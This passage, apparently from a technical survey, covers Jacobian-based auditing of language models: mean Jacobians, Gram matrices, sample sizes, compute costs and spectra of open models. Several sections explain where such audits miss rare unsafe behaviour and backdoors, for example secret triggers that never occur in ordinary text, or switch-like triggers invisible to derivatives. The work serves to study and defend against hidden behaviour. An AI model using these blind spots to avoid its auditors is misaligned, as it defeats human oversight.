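The last term is the part of the sensitivity that varies between inputs. An auditor who has both averages can compute it for any direction. If it is large, the mean Jacobian may be misleading in that direction. *Shared active subspace for multivariate vector-valued functions* (2024) describes a variant for functions with one output. The variant adds the outer product of the mean gradient with itself to $M$, which gives extra weight to consistent effects.

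Other uses depend on the sign. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses the linearity of averages to show that, if $u$ is the vector that maps the final state to a token's score, then a small step in the direction $\bar J^\top u$ raises that token's average score fastest. The mean Gram matrix cannot supply such a direction. Replacing each $J_i$ by $Q_i J_i$, where $Q_i$ is any rotation of the output, leaves the matrix unchanged, so it cannot distinguish a direction that makes the model refuse from one that makes it comply.

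### Active subspaces

Engineers used the mean Gram matrix $M$ long before anyone applied it to language models. For a simulation with one output, each $J_i$ is a single row, the gradient, and the leading eigenvectors of $M$ span the "active subspace". *Discovering an active subspace in a single-diode solar cell model* (2014) traces the name to Russi's 2010 doctoral thesis. In machine learning, the same matrix is called the average gradient outer product. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) also computes it with respect to intermediate layers, as an auditor of a language model would.

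The extension to many outputs, and a guarantee for it, come from Zahm, Constantine and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient-based dimension reduction of multivariate vector-valued functions*. Suppose the inputs follow a standard normal distribution and $f_r$ is the best approximation to $f$ that uses only the $r$ leading eigenvectors of $M$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f - f_r\|^2 \le \sum_{i>r} \lambda_i(M).$$

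The discarded eigenvalues bound the error an auditor introduces by ignoring the corresponding directions. Zahm and colleagues also allow a weight matrix $R$ on the outputs, which replaces $J^\top J$ with $J^\top R J$. If $R = W^\top W$, where $W$ is the unembedding matrix, $M$ measures changes in token scores instead of changes in the final state.

The bound can be misleading about which directions matter most. Zahm and colleagues illustrate this with sums of sines, and a case with two variables is enough:

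$$f(x_1, x_2) = \sin x_1 + \tfrac12 \sin 4x_2.$$

The eigenvalues of $M$ are about 0.57 for $x_1$ and 2.0 for $x_2$, so the matrix ranks $x_2$ first. But $x_1$ accounts for 0.43 of the variance of $f$ and $x_2$ for only 0.125, because the second sine is steep but has a small amplitude. For tiny steps, $f$ is more sensitive to $x_2$. An auditor who cares about larger changes should test them directly.

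Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, computed the matrix for an image encoder. They differentiated the final output with respect to the 384 numbers that represent each image patch after the first layer. For each image crop, they drew random output vectors $u$, computed $g = J^\top u$ with one VJP per vector, and averaged the products $g g^\top$, whose expected value is $J^\top J$. The fit used 100 images and took 35 seconds on one GPU. Of the 384 eigenvectors, 64 accounted for 76.5 per cent of the trace.

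Saini and colleagues then measured the difference between two images only along those 64 directions. They compared a photograph damaged by JPEG compression with the same photograph damaged by coloured noise, where the pixel error was nearly equal. The 64 directions contained 14.3 per cent of the squared change in the patch representations from compression and 6.4 per cent of that from noise. People also judged the compressed image to be much worse. An auditor could use the matrix in the same way to check whether an odd-looking internal state differs from normal ones along directions that affect the output.

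### Identical spectra with different directions

Compare two datasets of two inputs each. In dataset X, both Jacobians are $\mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$. In dataset Y, one is $\mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$ and the other $\mathrm{diag}(1, 2)$. Every input in both datasets has singular values 2 and 1, so the per-input spectra are identical. The mean Gram matrices differ:

$$M_X = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_Y = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

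The average over Y has no preferred direction, even though each input has one. Ostrow and colleagues prove a general version of this result for the mean Jacobian. They take Jacobians with the same rapidly decaying singular values and assign the values to a fixed set of directions in random order. As the number of inputs grows, all the singular values of the mean converge to the same number. With the values 4, 2 and 1, that number is 2.33, and the root-mean-square gains converge to 2.65. Each input has an effective rank of 1.6, while both averages have an effective rank of 3. An auditor who computes effective rank from an average may therefore conclude that the model is sensitive to many directions, when at each input it is strongly sensitive to only a few. Ostrow and colleagues also found that the spectrum of the mean differed from the spectra of individual Jacobians in four open language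 models.

One chain of inequalities connects the largest gains:

$$\sigma_1(\bar J)^2 \;\le\; \lambda_1(M) \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sigma_1(J_i)^2.$$

A wide gap on the left means the inputs share a sensitive direction but respond to it differently, while a wide gap on the right means they don't share a sensitive direction. The three numbers are 0, 45 and 45 for the pair $A$ and $-A$, and 2.25, 2.5 and 4 for dataset Y.

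### Dilution of rare inputs

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 inputs, and one of them uses an extra direction $v$ with gain 10. The other 999 have no gain along $v$. Then

$$\|\bar J v\| = \frac{10}{1000} = 0.01, \qquad \sqrt{v^\top M v} = \sqrt{\frac{10^2}{1000}} \approx 0.32,$$

and the unusual input's own spectrum contains the full value of 10. Stacking does not help. The singular value of $S$ for this direction is also 10, but a direction that every input uses with gain 1 has a singular value of $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$ and still ranks far above it.

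A direction that only a fraction $p$ of inputs use needs a gain of $1/\sqrt p$ to contribute as much to the mean Gram matrix as a direction that all inputs use with gain 1. To contribute as much to the mean Jacobian, it needs a gain of $1/p$. For one input in a million, those gains are a thousand and a million. An unsafe behaviour this rare will hardly ever stand out in an average, and a larger dataset doesn't help, because the proportion of ordinary inputs stays the same.

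The average may also omit what a network has learned from rare inputs. In *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) examined a conjecture that the Gram matrix of a layer's weights is proportional to a power of the layer's mean Gram matrix. The conjecture usually holds approximately, but they constructed training settings in which the two are nearly uncorrelated.

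An auditor looking for rare behaviour should therefore compute some statistics for each input before averaging, and look at the extremes. A single abnormal input is as hard to detect from a median as from a mean. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* reports the median and the middle half of its per-text results for 1,000 texts. This is a sensible way to describe typical behaviour, but one abnormal text could not noticeably change either.

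Per-input spectra can also miss an unusual input. If ordinary inputs already have several singular values above 10, an input with one more will not stand out, even if the extra one lies along a direction where no other input has large gain. To find such an input, the auditor has to measure its gain along directions where the mean Gram matrix shows almost none.

### One summary per cluster

Between one average for everything and a separate spectrum for each input, an auditor can group similar inputs and compute a mean Gram matrix for each group. Xiong, Cai and Li (2021), in *Clustered active-subspace based local Gaussian Process emulator*, did this for functions with a single output. They grouped inputs by the angle between their gradients, using the distance

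$$1 - |\cos(g_i, g_j)|.$$

Taking the absolute value puts opposite gradients in the same group, where they could still cancel when averaged, so the mean Gram matrix remains the safer choice.

One of their test functions has 50 inputs. The signs of the first two determine which of four formulas applies, and each formula uses different variables. The ordinary active subspace found all seven directions that matter somewhere, but it did not show which of them matter together. A regression model built on those seven had a squared error of 81.7 per cent of the function's mean square, worse than the 67.5 per cent with no dimension reduction. With four clusters and two directions in each, the error was 20.3 per cent.

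For full Jacobians, a natural counterpart to the squared cosine is

$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(G_i G_j)}{\|G_i\|_F\,\|G_j\|_F}, \qquad G_i = J_i^\top J_i.$$

In the dilution example, if ordinary inputs have gain 1 along the same 4,095 other directions, any two of them have a similarity of 1. The unusual input has a similarity of 0.54 to any ordinary input, so clustering would probably separate it. If it were placed in a group of 50 instead, the root-mean-square gain along its extra direction would be 1.4 in that group's summary, up from 0.32.

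Adding clusters can increase the error. In *A local approach to parameter space reduction for regression and classification tasks*, Romor, Tezzele and Rozza (2021) show that splitting a cluster never raises the error bound, since each part can have its own best directions. They also give a counterexample in which the actual error rises. Its function has small, fast ripples in a narrow strip, much like the steep sine above. In another test by Xiong and colleagues, the error was 23.6 per cent with three clusters and 36.6 per cent with four.

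### Fitted linear maps and derivatives

Instead of differentiating a model, one can record its internal states $h$ at a middle layer and $y$ at the final layer, and fit a linear map from one to the other. Least squares gives

$$W^* = \mathrm{Cov}(y, h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

This matrix has the same shape as the mean Jacobian, but it shows how well one state predicts the other on the recorded data, while a derivative shows what would happen if somebody changed the state. Suppose the state at one position reflects the language of the prompt, but the model takes the language from other positions when it writes its answer. The fitted map will link the two states strongly, but the derivative will be zero because changing the state at that position has no effect on the other state. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) draws a similar contrast between the Jacobian lens, which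 comes from the model's derivatives, and the tuned lens, which uses a map trained to decode middle layers.

In one case the two matrices agree. If $y = f(h)$ and $h$ follows a normal distribution, then $W^* = \bar J$ exactly, by a result known as Stein's lemma. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, derive the difference for other smooth distributions with density $p$, mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

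$$W^* - \bar J = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(h) - \mathbb{E}f(h))\, r(h)^\top\big], \qquad r(h) = \nabla \log p(h) + \Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu).$$

The vector $r(h)$ is zero everywhere only for a normal distribution. For $f(h) = h^3$ and a standard normal $h$, the average derivative and the fitted slope are both 3. If $h$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average derivative is 1 and the slope is 0.6. Ostrow and colleagues object that the internal states of transformers are far from normally distributed, with a few extremely large values, so an auditor should not treat the two matrices as interchangeable. Yan and colleagues found that the discrepancy shrinks towards the last layer of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

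Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) note in *How to track your tangent space* that a fitted map depends only on the recorded states, while the mean Jacobian also depends on how the model responds along directions that the data never take.

A fitted map works better than the Jacobian summaries when a computation acts like a switch. Let $f(h) = \tanh(10h)$, and suppose $h$ is always either −1 or 1. The derivative at both points is less than a millionth, so $h$ would appear to have no influence in all four Jacobian summaries. The fitted slope is 1, because the output flips whenever $h$ does. A backdoor could behave like this if its trigger turns it fully on, so an auditor who suspects one should also test changes large enough to cross the threshold.

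## How many prompts and random vectors are needed, and what they cost

An auditor who summarises Jacobians over a dataset usually uses only a sample of the prompts the model might receive, and multiplies each prompt's Jacobian by a few random vectors instead of computing all of it. Each shortcut adds a random error. Adding prompts, each with new random vectors, reduces both errors, while adding vectors for the same prompts reduces only the second.

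Suppose the auditor wants the average trace of the Gram matrix over $N$ prompts and estimates each trace from $m$ test vectors. The variance of the result is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(V_{\text{prompts}} + \frac{V_{\text{vectors}}}{m}\right),$$

where $V_{\text{prompts}}$ is the variance of the true traces between prompts and $V_{\text{vectors}}$ is the average variance of an estimate from one vector. If the traces have a standard deviation of half their mean and each Gram matrix has an effective rank of 50, then 1,000 prompts with one Gaussian vector each give a standard error of 1.7 per cent. Using 32 vectors per prompt lowers it only to 1.6 per cent. Spending the same 32,000 products on 32,000 different prompts lowers it to 0.3 per cent.

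### The error from sampling prompts

Constantine and Gleich (2014), in *Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo*, worked out how many samples the mean Gram matrix needs. They used a matrix Bernstein inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent random matrices is likely to stray from its expected value. Their theorem covers functions with one output, but the proof also works for full Jacobians if no Jacobian has a singular value above some limit $L$. Let $\lambda_1$ be the largest eigenvalue of the true mean Gram matrix and $\hat\lambda_1$ its estimate from $N$ random prompts. For $\varepsilon$ up to 1,

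$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat\lambda_1 - \lambda_1| \ge \varepsilon\lambda_1\big] \le (d+1)\exp\!\left(-\frac{N\varepsilon^2\lambda_1}{4L^2}\right).$$

The width $d$ has little effect on the required number of prompts $N$, which grows only with the logarithm of $d$. For $d$ = 4,096, keeping the error below 10 per cent with 99 per cent probability takes about $5{,}200 \times L^2/\lambda_1$ prompts. An eigenvalue a tenth as large as $\lambda_1$ needs about 100 times as many prompts for the same relative accuracy.

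The ratio $L^2/\lambda_1$ compares the largest squared gain on any prompt with the average squared gain along the best direction. If all prompts have the same Gram matrix, the ratio is 1 and a single prompt is enough, so the bound is much higher than necessary. If the norms are heavy-tailed, with a few Jacobians much larger than the rest, the ratio can be very large. Suppose 999 prompts in 1,000 have a gain of 1 along some direction and the remaining one has a gain of 100. The average squared gain is 11, nearly all of it from the rare prompts, and the bound requires 4.7 million prompts, although about 83,000 would give a standard error of 10 per cent. But a sample of 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of containing none of the rare prompts, and the estimate would then be 1 instead of 11.

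*Verbalizable Representations* reports that language models' Jacobians are sometimes heavy-tailed enough for the choice of average to matter. Anthropic's researchers tried taking medians and discarding prompts with unusually large Jacobians, and the resulting lenses performed about as well as the default. Discarding outliers is harmless for a readout of typical behaviour, but it may remove the prompts an audit is meant to find.

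Yan and colleagues also found heavy tails within prompts. In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, a small share of the pairs of source and target positions accounted for most of the squared norm. They built Jacobian lenses from 200 examples and counted how often an expected intermediate concept appeared among the top ten tokens. The average count was 18.7 with all pairs, 22.1 with the strongest 20 per cent and 16.5 with the strongest 1 per cent.

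Jacobians from the same prompt are also not independent samples. To study individual spectra, Ostrow and colleagues computed 768 exact Jacobians per model, at eight positions in each of 96 texts. If the values of some statistic at any two positions in the same text have a correlation of 0.5, the 768 values give about as much information as 171 independent ones. An auditor also has to decide whether long prompts should count for more. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a set of lenses fitted on 25 documents, averages within each document first so that long documents do not count for more.

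In practice, Constantine and Gleich suggest estimating the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which means resampling the data with replacement many times and recomputing the eigenvalues each time. For a language model, the auditor should resample whole prompts. The bootstrap cannot account for prompts that are missing from the sample. In the example above, it would estimate zero uncertainty if the sample contained none of the rare prompts.

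### The error from random vectors

VJPs with random vectors can estimate the whole mean Jacobian. If the entries of $u$ are independent random signs, the average of $uu^\top$ is the identity, so the average of $u(u^\top J)$ is $J$. With $m$ fresh vectors for each of $N$ prompts, the estimate is

$$\hat J = \frac{1}{mN}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{m} u_{ik}\,(u_{ik}^\top J_i).$$

The squared length of $u$ is always $d$, so the average of $\|uu^\top J\|_F^2$ is $d\,\|J\|_F^2$. Subtracting $\|J\|_F^2$ gives the expected squared error from one vector, $(d-1)\|J\|_F^2$. Errors from independent vectors average out, which leaves

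$$\text{squared noise} \approx \frac{d}{mN} \times \text{mean of } \|J_i\|_F^2.$$

With $d$ = 4,096, $m$ = 32 and $N$ = 1,000, the factor is 0.13, so the noise is about 36 per cent as large as a typical Jacobian. If the Jacobians partly cancel and the squared norm of their mean is a quarter of their average squared norm, the noise is about 72 per cent as large as the mean.

*jspace-lenses*, an open replication of Anthropic's method, used these settings for Llama 3.1 8B and needed 128 times fewer backward passes than a full computation on the same prompts. If it drew new vectors for each prompt, its lens has the noise just calculated. This much noise may be acceptable for reading out tokens, because it is spread over 4,096 output dimensions and a token's score depends on only one direction in that space. If the Jacobians are largely similar, the standard error of a score is about $1/\sqrt{32{,}000}$,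 or 0.006, on a scale where a perfectly aligned token scores 1.

The estimate distorts singular values more. If every Jacobian were the identity, all the singular values of the true mean would be 1, but those of the estimate would range from about 0.41 to 1.84. An auditor could easily mistake this spread for real structure. But the estimate of a single dominant singular value would be only about 6 per cent too high.

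This noise averages out only if each prompt gets new random vectors. If the auditor used the same 32 vectors on every prompt, the squared noise would stay at 128 times the squared norm of the mean Jacobian, however many prompts they added. Reusing vectors helps only when comparing two similar models, as with traces.

The auditor can get a better estimate from the same number of backward passes by computing exact rows of the Jacobian instead of using random vectors. The auditor computes rows 1 to 32 for the first prompt, rows 33 to 64 for the second, and so on, returning to row 1 after 128 prompts. With 1,000 prompts in random order, each row is an average over about eight prompts. The only error comes from differences between the prompts' Jacobians. If these differences account for half of the Jacobians' average squared norm, the squared error is 0.064 times that average, half as much as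 with random signs.

Random vectors work much better for the mean Gram matrix. If the auditor averages $gg^\top$ with $g = J^\top u$, as Saini and colleagues did, the squared noise is at most about

$$\frac{r+1}{mN} \times \text{mean of } \|J_i^\top J_i\|_F^2,$$

where $r$ is the effective rank of each Gram matrix. With $r$ = 50 and the same 32,000 VJPs, the noise is about 4 per cent as large as a typical Gram matrix. The number of vectors therefore depends on how many directions carry the gain, and not on the width of the model. For their image encoder, eight vectors for each of 400 image crops were enough to find nearly the same 64 leading directions twice. Two fits with different crops and vectors had an overlap of 0.962, where 1 means identical subspaces. A fit to a single image typically overlapped the full one by only 0.72.

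### How much data the Jacobian lens needed

The best evidence on dataset size comes from the Jacobian lens, which multiplies an internal state by the mean Jacobian and decodes the result into tokens. Anthropic used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens and, for each sequence, ran one backward pass per output dimension, so its matrices contain no noise from random vectors. The researchers also varied the number of sequences from 1 to 1,000 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With as few as 10, the lens beat the tuned lens and the logit lens, which decodes the internal state directly, and more data improved it modestly.

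According to the documentation for Anthropic's *jacobian-lens* code, about 100 prompts give a usable lens, and *U-Space* (2026) used that many to fit one for the language model Magistral 1.1. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* says that ten prompts would make the method affordable even for frontier models.

These results measure how well the lens reads out concepts, and readout quality can level off while the matrix is still changing. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineering analysis of GPT-2 medium, measured the error in the matrix and found that it fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of prompts, so halving the error takes four times as many prompts. The error at layer 4 was about four times that at layer 20, so layer 4 would need about 16 times as many prompts for the same accuracy. An auditor comparing singular values between models should measure the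 error in those values and not rely on the ten-prompt result.

Splitting the prompts into two equal halves gives an estimate of the sampling error in the mean Jacobian. If $\bar J_A$ and $\bar J_B$ are the means of the two halves, the expected squared error of their average is about $\|\bar J_A - \bar J_B\|_F^2/4$. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)*, a lens for a model with about 950 billion parameters, includes a similar check. The lenses computed from its two halves of 125 prompts had a median similarity of 0.997 at the same layer.

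The average can converge and the two halves of the sample can agree even when the sample contains no example of a rare behaviour. If a behaviour occurs in one prompt in 10,000, there is a 90 per cent chance that 1,000 prompts contain no example of it. Both halves of the Inkling lens also came from Wikipedia text, so their agreement is little evidence of how the model processes code or conversations.

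### A budget for a model with 8 billion parameters

A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, or $2 \times 10^{12}$ for a model with 8 billion parameters and a 128-token prompt. Half the operations in an ordinary backward pass compute gradients for the weights. An auditor who needs only gradients for the internal states can skip these, leaving about as many operations as in the forward pass. For GPT-2 medium, *Anthropic's J-Lens* measured 0.95 times as many operations in the backward pass as in the forward pass, though the backward pass took 1.3 times as long.

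If a GPU performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, about 40 per cent of an H100's peak, one pass takes about 5 milliseconds. The full mean Jacobian for $d$ = 4,096 needs 4,096 backward passes per prompt, which take about 21 seconds. The table leaves out the single forward pass per prompt because it adds little time. The table also gives the time for 47 Lanczos steps (94 products), the number from the gap-free bound, assuming that each product takes as long as a pass.

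| Calculation | Products per prompt | 1,000 prompts | 1 million prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Jacobian, all rows | 4,096 | 6 GPU-hours | 5,800 GPU-hours |
| Mean Jacobian, 32 vectors per prompt | 32 | under 3 minutes | 46 GPU-hours |
| Largest singular value, one position per prompt | 94 | 8 minutes | 130 GPU-hours |
| Largest singular value, all 128 positions | 12,032 | 17 GPU-hours | 17,000 GPU-hours |

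A backward pass to the first layer goes through all the others, so the first two rows give means for every layer at once. Starting from a middle layer would halve the time.

Actual runs may take longer. The GPT-2 analysis reached only 12 per cent of its GPU's peak speed, and at that rate the 6-hour estimate would rise to almost 20 hours. For Inkling, each prompt took 526 seconds on eight H200 GPUs, or about 290 GPU-hours for 250 prompts.

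Separate spectra take more compute than a mean because positions and prompts can no longer share vector-Jacobian products. For the mean, the auditor can place the same output vector at all target positions, and one backward pass returns the summed effect of each source position. The separate matrices cannot be recovered from that sum. Computing them takes one backward pass per dimension for each target position, as *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) also reports, so 128 target positions would take 524,288 passes, or about 45 minutes, for a single prompt. Using 32 random vectors instead would be too noisy. Their noise averages out over 1,000 prompts, but for a single Jacobian it leaves a squared error of 128 times the Jacobian's squared norm.

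An auditor can save compute by screening prompts before running Lanczos. The 32 VJPs used for the mean also estimate each prompt's total gain, if the program saves their lengths. Running Lanczos on one position in each of the 10,000 prompts with the highest estimates, out of a million, would add only 1.3 GPU-hours to the 46. This would miss a prompt with one moderately unusual direction, because such a direction hardly changes the total gain.

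### Dividing the work between machines

Since a mean is a sum divided by a count, machines can process different prompts and combine their results exactly. If two machines have means $\bar J_A$ and $\bar J_B$ from $n_A$ and $n_B$ prompts, the overall mean is

$$\bar J = \frac{n_A \bar J_A + n_B \bar J_B}{n_A + n_B}.$$

Anthropic's code includes a function for this, and the Inkling lens was built by combining results from two eight-GPU machines in the same way. The formula also works for traces and mean Gram matrices, but not for singular values, so to get those the auditor has to merge the matrices first and then decompose the result.

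Each machine should draw its own random vectors for the estimate $\hat J$, because the noise from shared vectors would add up instead of averaging out. This differs from mergeable sketches, for which the machines should share random vectors.

Each machine can also keep a list of, say, the 100 prompts with the largest gains. Merging the lists and keeping the top 100 gives the same list that one machine would have produced from all the data. This list preserves rare prompts with large gains, which an average could hide.

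### Covering rare behaviour

If a behaviour occurs in a fraction $p$ of prompts, the chance that $N$ random prompts contain no example is $(1-p)^N$. This falls to 5 per cent at

$$N \approx \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

A sample of 1,000 prompts is therefore enough for behaviours that occur at least three times in 1,000 prompts. A behaviour that occurs once in a million prompts needs a sample of 3 million, which takes about 140 GPU-hours with 32 vectors per prompt. The auditor may need several examples to recognise a pattern, and about $16/p$ prompts are needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least ten.

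The auditor may still miss an example that is in the sample, because a mean dilutes it and a per-prompt statistic may not detect it. The rule also assumes that the sample resembles the prompts the model will receive. If a backdoor has a secret trigger that never occurs in ordinary text, $p$ is practically zero and random sampling will not find it.

Importance sampling can reduce the number of prompts needed by choosing those likely to show the behaviour more often. The auditor draws prompt $i$ with probability $q_i$ instead of its natural probability $p_i$, then multiplies its contribution by $p_i/q_i$ to keep the average correct. Suppose a behaviour occurs in one prompt in 100,000, and only in prompts about network security, which make up 1 per cent of the total. If the auditor takes half the sample from that category, the behaviour occurs once in 2,000 sampled prompts, and the auditor needs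 6,000 prompts instead of 300,000. Each security prompt then gets a weight of 0.02 and each of the others a weight of 1.98.

The best way to estimate the mean Jacobian is to draw prompts in proportion to the norms of their Jacobians, but the auditor doesn't know the norms before computing them. Constantine and Gleich point out the same difficulty for gradients. A few test vectors or a smaller model might give a rough guess. A bad guess can make the estimate worse, because a prompt with a large Jacobian and a tiny sampling probability $q_i$ will rarely be drawn, but will distort the average with its huge weight when it is. Drawing half the sample uniformly at random from all prompts prevents this, since no weight can then exceed 2.

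## What the Jacobian spectra of language models look like

To recognise an abnormal spectrum, an auditor needs to know what normal ones look like. Researchers have measured Jacobians in dozens of open language models that nobody suspects of hidden behaviour. They often find that a few directions account for most of the gain, and in the one model checked before and after training, training produced most of this concentration. The results vary widely between layers, token positions and models, and they also depend on how one measures the size of a change.

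### The detached Jacobian

Golden's detached Jacobian works because each of the main operations in a transformer has the form $A(x)\,x$, where the matrix $A(x)$ depends on the input $x$. If $A$ is frozen at its value for the prompt, the derivative is $A$, and multiplying this derivative by $x$ reproduces the output.

The activation function $f(x) = x\,s(x)$, where $s$ is the sigmoid, shows how the detached derivative differs from the true one. At $x = 2$, $s(2) = 0.881$ and $f(2) = 1.762$. The detached derivative is 0.881, and multiplying it by 2 gives the output. The true derivative is 1.091, and multiplying it by 2 gives 2.18, which doesn't match the output. But if $x$ rises to 2.1, the output rises by 0.109, as the true derivative predicts, while the detached one predicts a rise of 0.088.

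The difference is greater for normalisation, which divides a vector by its own size. Doubling the vector doesn't change the output, so the true derivative along the vector is zero. The detached derivative treats the divisor as a constant, so it has its full gain in that direction. An auditor who used it to measure sensitivity would wrongly conclude that the output is very sensitive to the vector's size.

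Golden reproduced the outputs of models up to Qwen 3 14B in double precision. An earlier version of the work, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), covered models up to Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights were compressed to 4 bits. The relative error in that version was about $10^{-6}$ in 32-bit arithmetic and $10^{-3}$ in 16-bit.

The detached matrices have very low stable rank. Over 100 short phrases, it averaged 1.06 for the first text token in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B. The minimum is 1, so a single direction held roughly 94 and 99 per cent of the squared gain. Some of this may follow from the construction. For a one-token prompt, the detached matrix, unlike the true Jacobian, has to map the embedding $x$ to the output $y$. Its largest singular value is therefore at least $\|y\|/\|x\|$, which is large if outputs are much longer than embeddings.

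Golden reads singular vectors by converting output directions into tokens with the unembedding and finding the input embeddings closest to each input direction. For the prompt about the bridge out of Marin, the words from Qwen 3 14B's early layers are unintelligible. By layer 25 they include "bridge" and "gateway", and in the last layers they also include "span", "deck" and the names of places with notable bridges. Golden also computed a detached Jacobian for "The Golden Gate" and mixed its output into a middle layer of Qwen 3 8B while the model processed another text. The model then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge, although Golden tried this on only three examples.

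Golden suggests examining the large singular vectors for bias, misinformation or toxic content. These vectors could show an auditor which concepts contribute to a particular answer, but not how close the model is to giving a different one, because the detached matrix is valid only at the exact input and changes greatly a short distance away.

### Alignment across layers and tokens

Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, used true derivatives to ask whether different layers amplify the same directions. They examined more than 30 models and left out the identity, so each of their matrices describes only what a layer adds to the residual stream. To compare layers $l$ and $l'$, they took the top $K$ singular vectors of layer $l'$ and computed

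$$A = U_{l'}^\top J_l V_{l'}.$$

If the two layers share their singular vectors, $A$ is diagonal and contains the top singular values of $J_l$. The coupling score is then 1, and it falls as $A$ departs from this form.

The trained models showed clear coupling between layers and between tokens within a text, while untrained models showed none. In two Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, coupling grew during training and became strongest between neighbouring layers. Average coupling accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in benchmark scores between models ($R^2 = 0.8$), more than parameter count, depth or width did. This is only a correlation, since longer training could raise both coupling and scores. An auditor who finds a difference in coupling between two models may therefore have found only that one is better trained.

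Coupling might matter because gains can compound. In an earlier version of the paper, Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024) considered layers that all write along the same directions they read from. If each of 20 such layers adds 10 per cent along one direction, a change in that direction grows by a factor of $1.1^{20} \approx 6.7$. If each layer instead wrote its 10 per cent to a new perpendicular direction that later layers ignored, the total change would be about 1.1 times as long as the original.

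Results in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* cast doubt on the assumption behind this calculation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the overlap between the main output directions of one layer's addition and the main input directions of the next was 0.019, compared with 0.016 expected by chance. In OLMo 3 7B, the overlap averaged 0.060 and reached 0.15 in some middle layers. These findings and those of Aubry and colleagues can both be true, because layers can share input directions with each other, and likewise output directions, even if the input directions differ from the output directions. The methods also differ, since Aubry and colleagues used whole prompts, while the residual-stream study gave each layer one token in isolation.

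### Eigenvalues and non-normality

Singular values measure only how much a matrix stretches vectors, while eigenvalues also depend on whether it turns them. A 90-degree rotation has singular values 1 and 1, like the identity, but its eigenvalues are $i$ and $-i$. In general, a pair of complex eigenvalues means that the matrix turns vectors within some plane as well as stretching or shrinking them.

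The residual-stream study averaged each layer's Jacobian, including the identity term, over 1,000 texts and then computed the eigenvalues for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. About 98 per cent were complex, which the study presents as evidence that the models process information through rotations. This percentage is weak evidence of learned structure, because a random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with independent Gaussian entries has about 51 real eigenvalues on average, so nearly 99 per cent of its eigenvalues are complex too.

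The study's results on non-normality are more informative. A matrix is normal if it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, and its singular values are then the absolute values of its eigenvalues. Otherwise the two can be far apart. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

has two eigenvalues of 0.5 but singular values of about 10.02 and 0.02. Applying the matrix once can make a vector ten times longer. Applying it again and again eventually shrinks every vector towards zero.

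Eigenvalues are therefore the right tool for a network that repeats one operation many times. Non-normality may explain why the Sudoku networks' states settled down even though their Jacobians had expanding directions. An ordinary language model applies each layer once, so long-run behaviour matters less, and singular values better measure how far a disturbance can grow.

One measure of non-normality, the Henrici departure, compares the squared eigenvalues with the squared Frobenius norm:

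$$\delta(J) = \frac{\sqrt{\|J\|_F^2 - \sum_i |\lambda_i|^2}}{\|J\|_F}.$$

The departure from normality is zero for normal matrices. The matrix from the two-variable example has eigenvalues 3 and 5 and a squared norm of 50, so its departure is $\sqrt{16/50} \approx 0.57$. In Llama, the departure fell from 0.91 in an early layer to 0.47 in a late one.

A second measure is the overlap between a layer's 64 strongest input directions and its 64 strongest output directions. It is 1 if the two sets span the same space and about 0.016 for random directions in Llama. The study calls layers with low overlap "rotation-dominated", although an exact rotation is itself a normal matrix. The table shows averages over early, middle and late layers. Its last column gives the effective rank of the product of all the layers' Jacobians.

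| Model | Overlap, early | Overlap, middle | Overlap, late | Effective rank, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 326 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 5.9 |

Late layers have a high overlap partly because they add relatively little to the residual stream, so the identity dominates. Without the identity, Llama's overlap is below about 0.20 in every layer. The untrained OLMo model also has a high overlap in its late layers, so the architecture explains that part of the pattern. Training lowers the overlap in the early and middle layers and cuts the effective rank from 326 to 42.

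The study computes effective rank from the entropy of the squared singular values. The values in the table are upper bounds on the effective ranks computed from traces. Llama's effective rank of 6.7 comes from a single-token setup and may differ on a real prompt.

To find out what causes the low rank, the study split each layer's average Jacobian into a part that contains the eigenvalues and a non-normal remainder. Removing the remainder from every layer of Llama raised the effective rank of the product from 7.1 to 45. Replacing the remainder with a random matrix of the same Frobenius norm raised the effective rank to 216. The concentration in a few directions therefore depends heavily on how training arranges the non-normal part, and an auditor who compared only eigenvalues could miss a large change in that part.

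### Singular values depend on the norm

It is tempting to treat the direction with the largest singular value as the most important one. But a singular value is a ratio of two lengths, and somebody has to choose how to measure length at each end. Suppose a Jacobian is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

so the first direction seems ten times as important as the second. If the next operation in the model divides the first output by 30, the gains after that operation are 0.33 and 1, and the second direction comes first.

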